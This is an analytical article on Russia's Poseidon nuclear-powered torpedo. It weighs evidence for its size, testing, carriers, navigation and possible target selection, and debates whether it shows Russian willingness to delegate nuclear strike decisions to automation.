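# How Western analysts read the claims of autonomy for Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo

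## What Poseidon is and what Russia has said about it

Poseidon is a Russian underwater weapon that carries a nuclear warhead, runs on a small nuclear reactor and has no crew. An earlier Russian name for it was Status-6, and NATO calls it Kanyon. Rubin, a submarine design bureau in St Petersburg, leads the work. Poseidon is shaped like a torpedo but is much larger, at about 20 metres long and up to 2 metres wide, compared with about seven metres long and half a metre wide for an ordinary heavy torpedo. President Vladimir Putin presented it in March 2018 together with Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Russia was still testing Poseidon in late 2026.

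Western analysts disagree about what it means that Poseidon has no crew. Some take it as a sign that Russia will give machines a role in delivering nuclear weapons that the United States would not. Others see it as a very long-range torpedo for retaliation that people would launch on orders, like any missile.

Part of the disagreement is over what kind of weapon Poseidon is. A delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that carries a nuclear warhead from launch to target and does not come back. The launch platform is the submarine, aircraft or ground launcher that fires it. Poseidon is a delivery vehicle, and its only known launch platforms are crewed submarines, a distinction that is easy to miss when the press calls it a drone. A second-strike weapon is meant to survive an enemy's nuclear attack and retaliate, so that the enemy gains nothing by striking first. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's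 doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, classes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon and expects it to be used after the opening exchange of warheads. Some analysts prefer the term "third-strike" because Poseidon would arrive so late.

### Size, speed and warhead

Putin has described the weapon far more through comparisons than measurements, so most of the published figures come from the Russian press or outside estimates. The 20 metres and 2 metres above appear in an October 2026 article in the Moscow newspaper Izvestia, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026). *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo, Putin says*, a Reuters report in Dawn, cites Russian media for a width of 1.8 metres and a weight of 100 tonnes. Nilsen gives a length of 24 metres and repeats unofficial figures of 10,000 kilometres for range and 1,000 metres for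 maximum depth. In 2018 Putin used the terms "intercontinentally" and "extreme depths". By February 2019 he was claiming unlimited range, as TASS (2019) reported, and fuel would hardly limit the range of a weapon with a reactor on board.

Russia's official claim for Poseidon's speed is higher than current estimates. In 2018 Putin said it was several times faster than submarines, the newest torpedoes and the fastest ships. Early estimates of 100 knots have fallen out of use. Izvestia gives an estimate of 60 to 70 knots (110 to 130 kilometres an hour), which would outrun any submarine but is not several times the speed of the fastest ordinary torpedoes, which exceed 50 knots. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military analyst, told Izvestia that a few types of torpedo might in theory catch it, with great luck. Even at a steady 70 knots, Poseidon would need more than three days to cover 10,000 kilometres,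 while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour.

Putin said in 2018 that Poseidon's reactor was a hundred times smaller than those in modern submarines, yet more powerful, and that it could reach full output 200 times faster. Outside guesses of 8 to 15 megawatts would put its output well below that of a large submarine's reactor. If they are roughly right, "more powerful" can only make sense relative to the reactor's size. Army Recognition's *Russia claims successful launch of Poseidon nuclear submarine drone* describes the usual estimate, a liquid-metal-cooled reactor driving a pump-jet (a propeller inside a duct), and notes that many technical claims remain unconfirmed.

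Russia has not stated the yield of Poseidon's warhead. Dawn reports that arms control experts estimate it at two megatons, well over a hundred times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and most specialists give similar figures. A far larger figure, 100 megatons, still appears in the press, as in Euromaidan Press' *Russia tests 100-megaton Poseidon torpedo capable of radioactive tsunami*. That would be about twice the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. In October 2025, Putin said that Poseidon is significantly more powerful than Sarmat, Russia's new heavy intercontinental missile. Sarmat can carry many warheads, and he did not say whether he meant one of them or all of them combined.

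The claim in that headline, that Poseidon could cause a tsunami, is also common on the Russian side, and Boltenkov makes it. It deserves some scepticism because the wave from an explosion spreads in every direction and fades much faster than the wave from a large earthquake. There is documentary evidence for radioactive contamination as an effect, though it is of an unusual kind.

### The slide of 2015

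In November 2015 Russian television showed Putin in a meeting with military commanders. The Polish think tank PISM, in *Russia’s Status-6 Nuclear Submarine Drone (Poseidon)*, says the footage revealed a slide describing a system called Status-6. According to the slide's text, as relayed by 凤凰网, the system was meant to hit important economic sites on an enemy's coast and cause assured, unacceptable damage by contaminating wide areas with radiation, making them unusable for military, economic or other activity for a long time.

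Few outsiders thought the leak was an accident. The Jamestown Foundation, in *Putin Unveils Array of Nuclear ‘Super Weapons’ Aimed at US* (2018), said it appeared deliberate, and The Barents Observer, a Norwegian newspaper that follows the Russian Arctic closely, says Moscow kept planting information about the weapon in state media for years afterwards. If the leak was deliberate, the slide is good evidence of what Russia wanted foreigners to believe but weaker evidence of a settled military requirement.

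The programme behind the broadcast was real. The shipyard had begun building Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry the weapon, in July 2014, more than a year earlier. According to Izvestia, the idea of a giant thermonuclear torpedo goes back to the 1950s, as an alternative to sending heavy warheads by missile. Rubin and the Makeyev rocket centre started preliminary studies around the end of the Soviet period, and prototypes went to sea from the mid-2000s with the rescue ship Zvezdochka and the test submarine Sarov. Putin insisted in 2018 that his new weapons were not Soviet leftovers, though he granted that they drew on some ideas of earlier designers. Poseidon appears to owe a lot to those ideas.

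### The address of 1 March 2018

Putin confirmed the weapon's existence in his annual address to the Federal Assembly, Russia's parliament. The speech is the fullest official statement of why Russia wanted the weapon. RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech* reproduces the Kremlin's English transcript with notes.

Putin said Russia needed the new weapons because of American missile defence. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could each defend only one region against ballistic missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and Putin listed what had followed: interceptors in Alaska and California, a site in Romania, another nearly complete in Poland, and ships near Russia's borders. He argued that unless Russia acted, its nuclear force would lose its value because all its missiles "could simply be intercepted". American defences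 are aimed mainly at weapons on ballistic trajectories, the high arcs that ordinary long-range missiles follow. Russia would therefore improve its ballistic missiles, including Sarmat, and also build weapons that do not follow such a path. Whether missile defence really explains Poseidon is disputed.

The first of these was Burevestnik, which had not yet been named. Putin described a low-flying, stealthy missile with a nuclear warhead, almost unlimited range and an unpredictable route, and said that Russia had successfully launched one in late 2017. He added that the missile could manoeuvre "for as long as necessary" because its range was not a constraint.

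Putin then presented Poseidon, also unnamed, as part of what he called a worldwide trend towards unmanned weapons. He said the vehicles were quiet, manoeuvrable and nearly invulnerable, and could carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The Kremlin's English version lists the targets as "aircraft groups", coastal fortifications and infrastructure. Interfax's *Russia designs 'fantastic' unmanned subs* has "aircraft carrier forces" instead of "aircraft groups", which is surely what he meant. He said the reactor had finished a test cycle of many years in December 2017, which "enabled us to begin developing" a strategic weapon with a massive nuclear charge. So by his own account, Russia had a vehicle and a reactor in March 2018 but had not yet finished developing the weapon.

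In his address, Putin called Poseidon "unmanned", not autonomous, and he did not mention artificial intelligence anywhere in the part about weapons. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is on board. He did not say how the vehicle would navigate, whether anyone could contact it after launch, or what would have to happen before launch. Later official language is much the same. Putin said "unmanned" again in October 2025. When the submarine Khabarovsk was ready to enter the water that November, the defence ministry spoke of "robotic systems of various types", as Janes reported in *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems* (2025). In July 2026 Putin called Poseidon in essence a crewless underwater vehicle, according to Петров (2026), in *Беспилотный подводный аппарат "Посейдон" вскоре поставят на боевое дежурство*. The word "autonomous" had entered official American usage a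 month before the address, in the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review.

In July 2018 the defence ministry again described Poseidon as a weapon against carrier groups and coastal targets. *Russia tests nuclear-capable Poseidon super torpedo* (The Express Tribune, 2025) includes a still from an animated video of the weapon released on 19 July. A launch crew can enter a port's position days in advance, but a carrier group moves, so something has to find it at the end of the torpedo's journey.

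### The test of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, while visiting wounded soldiers in a Moscow hospital, Putin announced that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. TASS's *Poseidon, media access to trapped Kiev forces, soldiers’ heroism* quotes him as saying that, for the first time, a submarine had launched the vehicle with its booster motor and the nuclear power plant had then started and driven it "for a certain period of time". The quoted remarks include no distance, speed, depth or place, and nothing about how the vehicle navigated.

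TWZ's *Powered Test Of Poseidon Nuclear Torpedo, Putin Claims* infers from Putin's "for the first time" that earlier launches at sea had not involved a running reactor. In January 2023, TASS had reported "throw tests" of Poseidon mock-ups from the submarine Belgorod and, days later, the manufacture of a first batch of the weapons. If that inference is right, Russian state media announced finished weapons almost three years before one ran on its own reactor after leaving a submarine. Other announced milestones in the programme also warrant caution.

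The Poseidon test has no public confirmation from outside Russia, whereas the flight of the Burevestnik cruise missile a week earlier was partly confirmed. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) records the claim by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, that Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres over 15 hours. The head of Norway's Intelligence Service then confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but not those figures, according to Radio Canada International's *Norway says Russia launched Burevestnik missile from Novaya Zemlya in Arctic* (2025). The Barents Observer reports that the same service would not comment when asked about Poseidon. This proves little, since the service may have detected the test and preferred not to reveal how. But Army Recognition also points to the lack of any instrument data, and the only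 public evidence is Putin's word. It seems likely that some test took place, but how far or how well the vehicle ran is unknown.

### Carriers and combat duty

The Sevmash shipyard in Severodvinsk launched the submarine Khabarovsk on 1 November 2025, three days after the announcement. According to Nilsen, it has a shortened Borei missile submarine hull, without the missile section, and can reportedly carry six Poseidons. The navy originally expected it in 2020. It first went to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs, for trials in the White Sea. Neither the shipyard nor state media had published anything about the voyage when Nilsen wrote.

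Lenta.ru's *Стали известны новые детали о российском «Посейдоне»* (2026) quotes the commander of the Russian navy, Admiral Alexander Moiseev, as saying on 26 July, a few weeks before those trials, that the fleet already had a Poseidon carrier. He did not name it, but he almost certainly meant Belgorod rather than Khabarovsk. Belgorod is a converted submarine of the older Oscar II class that entered service in 2022, and TWZ's *Russia's new nuclear torpedo carrying submarine has been launched* counts it as the first known Poseidon carrier and Khabarovsk as the second. Moiseev added that Putin had already spoken of the carrier in public. This also points to Belgorod, because in February 2019 Putin promised that the first Poseidon submarine would be launched that spring, and Belgorod was launched in April. Khabarovsk is the lead boat of a class designed to carry Poseidon, and The Insider's *Russian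 submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) calls it the first "standard" carrier.

A submarine built to carry Poseidon can enter service before the weapon does. On the day of Moiseev's remark, Putin told sailors in St Petersburg that Poseidon was in its final stage and that work was moving towards placing it on combat duty. The military analyst Dmitry Kornev told Izvestia that the trials were probably being conducted from Belgorod and would probably finish there before fleet units received the weapon. Khabarovsk may need another year or two before delivery.

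The latest forecast also comes from Izvestia's article of 29 October 2026. Experts consulted by the newspaper, not officials, predicted that the first Poseidons would go on combat duty in the ocean before 2030. No newer report of a test or deployment seems to have appeared by early December.

The same article is ambiguous about what such duty would involve. Its experts expect Russia to build more submarines of Khabarovsk's type because at least one must always be on duty at sea, which suggests that the torpedoes would stay aboard, under a crew's control, until an order comes. According to Lenta.ru's summary, *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане* (2026), however, Boltenkov says Poseidon would lie motionless somewhere in the ocean until a signal activates it. An armed weapon would then be alone at sea before anyone had decided to strike. The phrase Putin used in July, "combat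 duty", fits either arrangement.

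## What the weapon would do by itself after launch

Once people in Moscow have decided to strike and a submarine crew has launched a Poseidon, the weapon has to find its way across an ocean. It may also have to avoid the ships and aircraft hunting for it and, if it is meant to hit a ship, find that ship. "Autonomous" can refer to any of these tasks, but they differ greatly in what they leave to the machine. Missiles have steered themselves for decades, but a weapon that chose which ship to attack would also be choosing what a nuclear warhead destroys.

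### How Poseidon came to be called autonomous

Analysts disagreed about what to call the weapon from the week it appeared on Russian television. Felgenhauer (2015), in *Russia Leaks Data About Doomsday Underwater Nuclear Drone*, described it as an unmanned drone, while Brookings' *Russia's perhaps-not-real super torpedo*, working from the same slide, described it as a long-range torpedo. The same split appeared in December 2016, after reports of a test launch from the submarine Sarov. The naval analyst H I Sutton, in *Sub-surface news from Russia* (2016), thought the weapon was "actually closer to a giant torpedo" than to an unmanned submarine. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Pentagon Deems Russian Nuclear-Capable Drone Sub a 'Major Strategic Threat'* (2016), called it "not just a torpedo" but a robotic submersible.

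"Autonomous" became the official American word for the weapon in early 2018. A draft of the Nuclear Posture Review that leaked that January called it an "undersea autonomous torpedo", although the headline of the Washington Free Beacon's *Pentagon Confirms Russia Building Underwater Nuclear Drone* called it a drone. The published version, the US Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), kept the phrase. A chart on the page before lists the weapon as "Status-6 AUV", short for autonomous underwater vehicle. Neither the chart nor the text defines "autonomous".

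Calling Poseidon "autonomous" may not mean much. Engineers use "autonomous underwater vehicle" (AUV) to distinguish a vehicle that runs on its own from one that a pilot steers through a cable. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, also use the word broadly. They mostly have in mind older software that follows if-then rules that experts wrote in advance, and they speak of "full autonomy" when a system works without human supervision for a period of time. A ballistic missile in flight meets that definition, and Poseidon would too, even with very simple software.

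### Finding its way

Poseidon almost certainly navigates by itself, because nobody could steer it at the depths Russia claims. Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity, and it absorbs higher frequencies faster. A wave loses about 63% of its strength over each "skin depth", which in seawater is roughly 250 metres divided by the square root of the frequency in hertz. Signals from navigation satellites, at more than a billion hertz, die out within centimetres. The very low frequencies that navies use to reach submarines, around 20,000 hertz, have a skin depth of just under two metres and are useful down to perhaps 20 metres. Russia also has a transmitter that works at about 82 hertz, where the skin depth is 28 metres. It can send a few characters at a time to a submarine a couple of hundred metres down, but at 1,000 metres less than a trillionth of the signal's strength would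 remain.

Sputnik's 2016 report that navy ships would control the vehicle remotely with "ultra-long waves" is hard to believe. The antennas for the lowest frequencies stretch for tens of kilometres on land, and the signals carry too little information to steer anything. At most, such a transmitter might get a short coded message to a Poseidon that had risen to a shallower depth.

Like Poseidon, intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles steer themselves after launch, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. They use inertial guidance, sometimes combined with star sightings. An inertial system starts from a known position and calculates its current one by measuring every turn and acceleration. It needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam, but small errors build up. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, and it coasts for most of the remaining half hour.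 Poseidon might have to keep track of its position for more than three days. If its system drifted by one nautical mile a day, which would be respectable for naval equipment, it would be about six kilometres off at the end of a 10,000-kilometre run. A two-megaton warhead might still destroy a city despite that error, but the vehicle could run aground on its way into a harbour.

An unsigned Russian article, translated as Military Review's *Poseidon will go into battle, guided by the seabed*, proposes that Poseidon correct the drift by checking its position against the shape of the ocean floor. It estimates that inertial guidance alone would be enough for about a day before such a check was needed. The American Tomahawk cruise missile does something similar over land, measuring the height of the ground beneath it and comparing the result with stored maps. These maps cover up to 64 patches,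 each seven or eight kilometres long, which together make up about a quarter of a 2,000-kilometre route. Between patches the missile relies on inertial guidance. Poseidon would need fewer patches for a given distance, since deep water disturbs a vehicle much less than air disturbs a low-flying missile. Russia would have to survey only those patches, not the whole Atlantic floor, and the maps would stay accurate for a very long time because sediment in the middle of the Atlantic builds up by about two centimetres in a thousand years.

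The sonar is the weak point in this argument. Tomahawk's method tolerates height errors of about a metre, and the article cites detailed pictures of warships lying 1,450 and 5,400 metres down as evidence that sonar can match this. But searchers usually take such pictures from vehicles close to the wreck, whereas Poseidon might have several kilometres of water beneath it. If the sonar sends out pulses, hunters can also listen for them. The method looks feasible, and Military Review makes a decent case for it, but that case does not show that Russia has built such a system.

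Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology at the Center for Naval Analyses, told C4ISRNET in May 2018 that details of the technology behind Poseidon's autonomy were "scarce, at best". He supposed that it would follow pre-programmed routes. He also mentioned Galtel, a small Russian underwater robot that had been mapping the seabed off Syria using onboard AI, and thought similar technology might one day guide Poseidon. This is speculation, but it is sensible, because if there is any AI on board, reading the seabed is a likely use for it. Such a system would help the weapon determine its position but would not choose its target.

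H I Sutton's *Killing KANYON* adds a possible motive for doing without satellites. Such a weapon could still retaliate after Russia had lost its satellites in a war.

### Evading hunters

Much less evidence supports the claim that Poseidon would use AI to evade pursuit. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the Russian government had said little about AI in the weapon, but that a Russian source suggested it might use AI to get past anti-submarine forces. The source is a single article by Vladimir Tuchkov, a Russian military commentator, in the online newspaper Svobodnaya Pressa on 11 December 2016. Horowitz and colleagues add in their footnote that Sutton disputes it. They call the ability "notional" when they consider how it might affect Russian confidence in retaliation.

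Sputnik summarised Tuchkov's article the next day, writing that "elements of artificial intelligence" would "hypothetically" let the vehicle act independently thousands of kilometres from its submarine. Sputnik does not attribute this claim to Tuchkov or anyone else, and the sentence does not mention evasion. It calls Tuchkov an independent analyst and gives no sign that he had inside information. He also put the weapon's charge at 100 megatons, far more than most specialists now accept.

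Later sources repeat the claim without the "might". One widely read online table of Poseidon's specifications lists its guidance as "GLONASS satellite guidance, also AI guidance", with no source for either. Signals from GLONASS, Russia's satellite navigation system, could not reach a vehicle 1,000 metres down. The AI entry may go back to Tuchkov too, but without a citation there is no way to tell.

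H I Sutton expects a much plainer weapon, with route planning that is "simple (read *reliable*)" and fairly direct. He thinks it will rely on speed and depth to survive, and he rejects the idea that it is quiet. His account of how NATO might stop Poseidon helps explain why he sees little need for clever manoeuvres. A weapon chasing it from behind would probably fail, so defenders would have to drop sensors and torpedo-carrying mines across its path and wait. Poseidon would gain little by dodging pursuers it already outruns, and at full speed its own noise would make them hard to hear.

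Sutton's view is also an inference, though better grounded than Tuchkov's, and it has weaknesses. If NATO built the barriers he describes, a direct route would become riskier, and Russia would have a reason to program detours. Poseidon also cannot stay deep all the way to a port. Off New York the continental shelf lies less than 200 metres down and extends for well over 100 kilometres, so even at full speed the weapon would spend roughly its last hour in shallow water. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, a briefing paper for the Hertie School in Berlin, notes that it might travel more slowly to reduce noise. At lower speed it could detect more by sound and would have more reason to avoid what it detected.

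None of this requires AI in the modern sense. Planners could program turns and depth changes into the route before launch, or include a rule that the vehicle dives and turns away when it detects a sonar pulse. Hruby, in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, identifies avoiding interception as the main characteristic of both Poseidon and Burevestnik, but Poseidon avoids missile defences simply by travelling under water. Even if it evaded pursuers, Poseidon would still be heading for the target that people had given it.

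### Finding a target

A port does not move, so planners can load its position before launch, as they do for a ballistic missile, and the weapon does not have to select a target. Aircraft carriers are harder because they move. PISM points out that they were a late addition to the public list of targets.

A carrier can sail at about 30 knots. If Poseidon travels at 70 knots, the carrier can move about 430 kilometres in any direction for every 1,000 kilometres the weapon covers. After a launch from 5,000 kilometres away, the carrier could be anywhere in a circle more than 2,000 kilometres in radius by the time the weapon arrived. Even a two-megaton explosion would endanger ships over a distance of kilometres, not hundreds of kilometres, so somebody or something would have to find the carrier again.

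Lemmer, drawing on Hruby, describes two ways Poseidon could track ships. Russian commanders could send it updates, or it could follow the ships itself, for example with passive sonar, which listens without sending out pulses. Both are hard to do without risking detection. To receive more than a small amount of information, the vehicle would have to come close to the surface or put up an antenna. To listen well, it would have to slow down, giving up some of the speed that protects it. Horowitz and colleagues also warn that a Poseidon able to take instructions from outside might be more open to malfunction or to interference by a third party.

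Because of these difficulties, some analysts doubt the anti-ship role altogether, including Michael Kofman, a specialist on the Russian military whom Lemmer cites. H I Sutton takes the role more seriously, partly because Russia's promotional videos emphasise it, though he says only that Poseidon can "reportedly" hit moving targets. Peter Pry, an American nuclear strategist, went furthest, arguing in 2019 that Poseidon's main purpose was to destroy American, British and French missile submarines. That seems far-fetched. Missile submarines are built to be almost silent, and a single fast, noisy vehicle would be worse at finding and following them than a large fleet of cheap drones, which Horowitz and colleagues doubt could do so reliably.

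Ordinary torpedoes have homed in on the sound of ships since the Second World War, but a crew normally picks the ship first and fires from fairly close by. If Poseidon had to search a large area hours or days after launch, it would need some way to tell a carrier from a tanker, and it would be selecting a target, at least in a limited sense. This too would be possible without advanced AI. The American CAPTOR, a moored mine from the Cold War, detected submarines by sound and released a torpedo at them by itself. It carried a conventional explosive, so the harm from a mistake would have been limited to one vessel and its crew. Horowitz and colleagues warn that with a nuclear warhead, a wrong choice could escalate a war or hit a third country, even though people had deliberately ordered the strike.

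In 2019, some Western analysts found "no evidence" that Poseidon could select its own targets. Three years later, Lemmer still listed the extent of its autonomy as an open question, and Putin's remarks on the October 2025 test did not settle it. Russia would have good reason to keep an ability to select targets secret, so the lack of evidence is not strong proof that Poseidon lacks it. But no specific evidence supports the claim that Poseidon has it.

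### Torpedo or drone

H I Sutton's *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified* makes the fullest case against calling Poseidon a drone. Sutton objects to the idea that it is a roaming underwater robot that could scout, or creep into a harbour and wait, though his title shows that he accepts the word "autonomous".

Much of his argument concerns the hardware. A roaming vehicle would need a buoyancy system to hover or rise without driving itself forward, and small thrusters to manoeuvre at low speed. The leaked drawing appears to show no buoyancy system, and he sees no sign of thrusters. Torpedoes generally lack this equipment. Former US Navy submariner Bryan Clark explains in Warrior Maven's *Just how much of a threat is Russia's Status-6 nuclear torpedo* that they tend to be heavier than the water they displace. Such a vehicle sinks if it stops moving. A scout would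 also have little use for Poseidon's speed and depth.

Sutton also asks why Russia would put a drone with unlimited range into a launch tube aboard a huge submarine when it could launch one from a pier more cheaply. This argument is less convincing, because the same question applies to a torpedo with unlimited range. Russia would probably choose the submarine for either weapon if it were meant for retaliation, because an enemy could destroy a pier in the first minutes of a war but would have to find a submarine first.

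He attributes part of the confusion to images of a different vehicle. The Russian defence ministry's video of Poseidon also showed Harpsichord, an underwater vehicle that the submarine Belgorod can carry. Harpsichord is much smaller, runs on batteries and really is a drone. Russian state media have since used images of it to illustrate stories about Poseidon.

The buoyancy argument is the strongest of these, but it depends on a 2015 drawing that Russia may have leaked on purpose, and the design may have changed since. H I Sutton himself says it is still uncertain how Russia means to use the weapon. The hull's shape also reveals very little about the software inside, since a torpedo could carry a program for recognising ships as easily as a drone could. The shape doesn't rule out a Poseidon that waits for orders away from its submarine either, because one lying in a container on the seabed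 would need neither buoyancy tanks nor thrusters.

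## The case that it shows willingness to delegate

If people choose a target and a weapon only steers itself there, people still make the decision to strike. The more worrying claim about Poseidon concerns what Russia might do with it before anyone has decided to strike. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre 2024) makes this claim most directly. It cites Poseidon and Perimeter, the Soviet-built "dead hand" system, as signs that other countries "might be willing to take risks that U.S. policymakers would find unacceptable". Depp and Scharre both worked at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Scharre also co-wrote the 2019 paper by Horowitz and colleagues, which supplies much of the reasoning behind the claim.

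Taken together, the two texts make an argument in four steps:

1. Poseidon puts a nuclear weapon on a vehicle with no crew.
2. Russia could send that vehicle to sea before anyone had decided to strike.
3. While the vehicle was on patrol, part of that decision would rest with its communications and onboard automation.
4. American officers reject such systems and Russia is building one, so Russia accepts risks that the United States does not.

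### A nuclear weapon with no crew

The lack of a crew proves very little, since missiles don't carry one either. Depp and Scharre accept this, but they are troubled by crewless vehicles that can come back, such as drone bombers. People who launch a nuclear missile have already decided to strike, but they might send up a drone bomber only as a warning, or to have it nearby in case they decide to strike later.

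Poseidon looks more like a missile by that test. Depp and Scharre want the United States to renounce nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable uncrewed platforms". Nothing public suggests that Russia could recover and reuse a launched Poseidon, so their proposed ban would probably not cover it, even though they cite it in arguing for the ban. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also has some trouble classifying it. He discusses it under the heading of crewless platforms but calls it "more a torpedo than a platform".

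But whether the vehicle can return may be the wrong test. Horowitz and colleagues note in a footnote that launching a one-way weapon need not mean anyone has authorised a strike if the weapon can loiter. A Poseidon that waited at sea for orders would raise most of the same worries as a drone bomber on patrol.

### Sending it out early

Depp and Scharre offer little evidence that Russia plans to use Poseidon this way. They call its intended use "unclear", add that it could change, and say only that Russia could "in principle" send it on patrol. Horowitz writes that Poseidon could in theory stay near the American coast for years, but cites no evidence that Russia plans to keep it there.

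Russia would have a motive to station Poseidon near its target in advance. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that, at 70 knots, it would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea but less than 11 from near Bermuda. A weapon already in place could arrive before the war ended, and no submarine would have to risk approaching the American coast to launch it.

Keeping a Poseidon there would be much harder. A torpedo that is heavier than water has to keep moving or lie on the bottom. Moving for months would make noise and wear out machinery that nobody could repair, so lying on the bottom is the more plausible way to wait.

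This is close to what Dmitry Boltenkov had in mind when he spoke of a motionless Poseidon waiting for a signal. His remark deserves attention as a Russian idea of how the weapon might work, but he is not an official. Russia would also have less need for the extra submarines that Izvestia's experts expect it to build if the torpedoes could wait alone for years.

Other Russian comments don't settle the matter. Alexander Stepanov, a security expert at a Russian state academy, told TASS in July 2026 that several Poseidons on combat duty in the world's oceans could hit almost any adversary, but he could have meant torpedoes aboard submarines. According to Sputnik, Vladimir Maltsev, the head of a Russian movement that supports the navy, said that October that the submarines Belgorod and Khabarovsk were the weapon's carriers. He mentioned no other launcher.

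Horowitz and colleagues also say that Russia has "reportedly" developed a seabed launcher for Poseidon, citing only H I Sutton. Some accounts call this version Skif, but Russian reports have mostly used that name for a ballistic missile that would wait on the seabed. There seems to be no public evidence that Russia has deployed either.

A seabed launcher far from Russia would also breach the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which binds Russia and forbids countries to place nuclear weapons or their launchers on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from their own coasts. Russia might argue that a torpedo resting on the bottom under its own power is no different from a submarine doing so, which the American government did not consider a breach when it negotiated the treaty. A fixed launcher in Russian waters would be legal, and Russia could guard it and connect it to the shore by cable. It would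 then be much like an underwater missile silo, but Russia would lose the advantage of having the torpedo wait close to its target.

Russia could probably leave a Poseidon at sea, at least for a time, before deciding to strike. The evidence that it intends to do so consists of one analyst's remark and a second-hand report of a launcher.

### Burevestnik as a comparison

Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile, might wait in the air instead. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) say they think it could fly for tens to hundreds of hours. They measured the missile from official Russian videos by comparing it with objects of known size, such as a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck, then modelled its drag, engine and reactor. They estimate that it is about 9.5 metres long, flies below the speed of sound and needs roughly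 4.3 megawatts of reactor heat to cruise. Radiation would damage its structure, electronics and lubricants, probably long before the fuel ran out, and they expect this to limit any tactics that depend on loitering.

Even a few dozen hours of flight would let Russia launch during a crisis and decide later whether to attack. Hecla and Kemp suggest that Russia could get the missiles into the air before an enemy destroyed them on the ground, or use them for a delayed, "dead-hand-like" attack after its leaders had died. They call all of this speculative because almost nothing is publicly known about how Russia would command the weapon.

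An early launch would put Russia's leaders under time pressure. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, Burevestnik cannot land and return to service, so within days they would have to use it or let it crash with a reactor and probably a warhead on board. The missile would also be hard to hide. Hecla and Kemp calculate that neutrons escaping from the reactor would make at least 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas in the surrounding air per megawatt-hour, or about 500 terabecquerels a day at cruising power. Most of it would be argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity in under two hours but remains detectable for many hours.

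In one respect, Burevestnik is better suited than Poseidon to launching first and deciding later, because commanders can reach it by radio in flight. Poseidon could probably wait far longer on the seabed, but it would be much harder to contact. Neither looks like a good weapon for long patrols, and the modelling gives no reason to think Burevestnik would choose for itself when to attack.

### Waiting for an order

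Horowitz and colleagues argue that leaders who send crewless launch platforms on patrol have "effectively delegated the decision to start nuclear war" to some mix of communications links and onboard automation. For an armed Poseidon left at sea, this would go too far if the weapon did nothing until it received a coded order from Moscow. An American Minuteman missile also waits for years in a silo with nobody inside, connected by cable to a crew in a bunker kilometres away. Its electronics respond to a launch order, but people decide to strike, and the same would be true of such a Poseidon.

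The case for delegation depends largely on what Poseidon does when it receives no messages. If it stays where it is, people still decide whether to attack, and the main danger for Russia is that the order never arrives. If it attacks when messages stop, its software has to distinguish the destruction of Moscow from a broken antenna. That would be full delegation, and it would be reckless because an underwater weapon would be out of contact much of the time anyway. No public source shows that Poseidon works this way.

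Some awkward cases fall in between. If a foreign salvage ship tried to lift a waiting Poseidon off the seabed, the weapon would need instructions to disable itself, flee or do nothing. People would write those instructions in advance, but the weapon would apply them with nobody there to notice if the ship was, for example, laying a cable.

The argument is stronger on the risk of losing control of the weapon. Depp and Scharre recall that a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from Arizona to Denver in 2017 after its operators lost contact, and that an American RQ-170 stealth drone ended up in Iranian hands in 2011. Horowitz and colleagues add the risk of hacking, including by a third party that wanted to start a war between two others. Cutting the vehicle's communications would remove some ways to hack it, but then nobody could recall it. A Poseidon alone on a distant seabed would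 also lack a silo's fences, guards and fault-reporting cable, which would be a good reason for alarm about putting one there. But a government might accept the risk of losing a weapon while still refusing to let software decide when to use it.

### What American officers have said

The contrast with the United States rests largely on one remark. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, was discussing the B-21, a new bomber that may be able to fly without a crew. He said that "if you had to pin me down, I like the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. Depp and Scharre read this as a statement that the B-21 would always carry a crew when it carried nuclear weapons, but the quoted words are closer to a strong preference. An Air Force planning report from the same decade also said that nuclear strike by drones might not be technically feasible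 without new safeguards and might not be considered even then.

Depp and Scharre said in 2024 that this reluctance was "not official policy", and that does not seem to have changed. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress said in the annual defence law that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Both seem to rule out a drone that attacked without a human order, but not one that carried a warhead on patrol and attacked only when ordered. Horowitz wrote in spring 2026 that the United States had decided not to pursue a crewless nuclear B-21, but his evidence was again Rand's remark.

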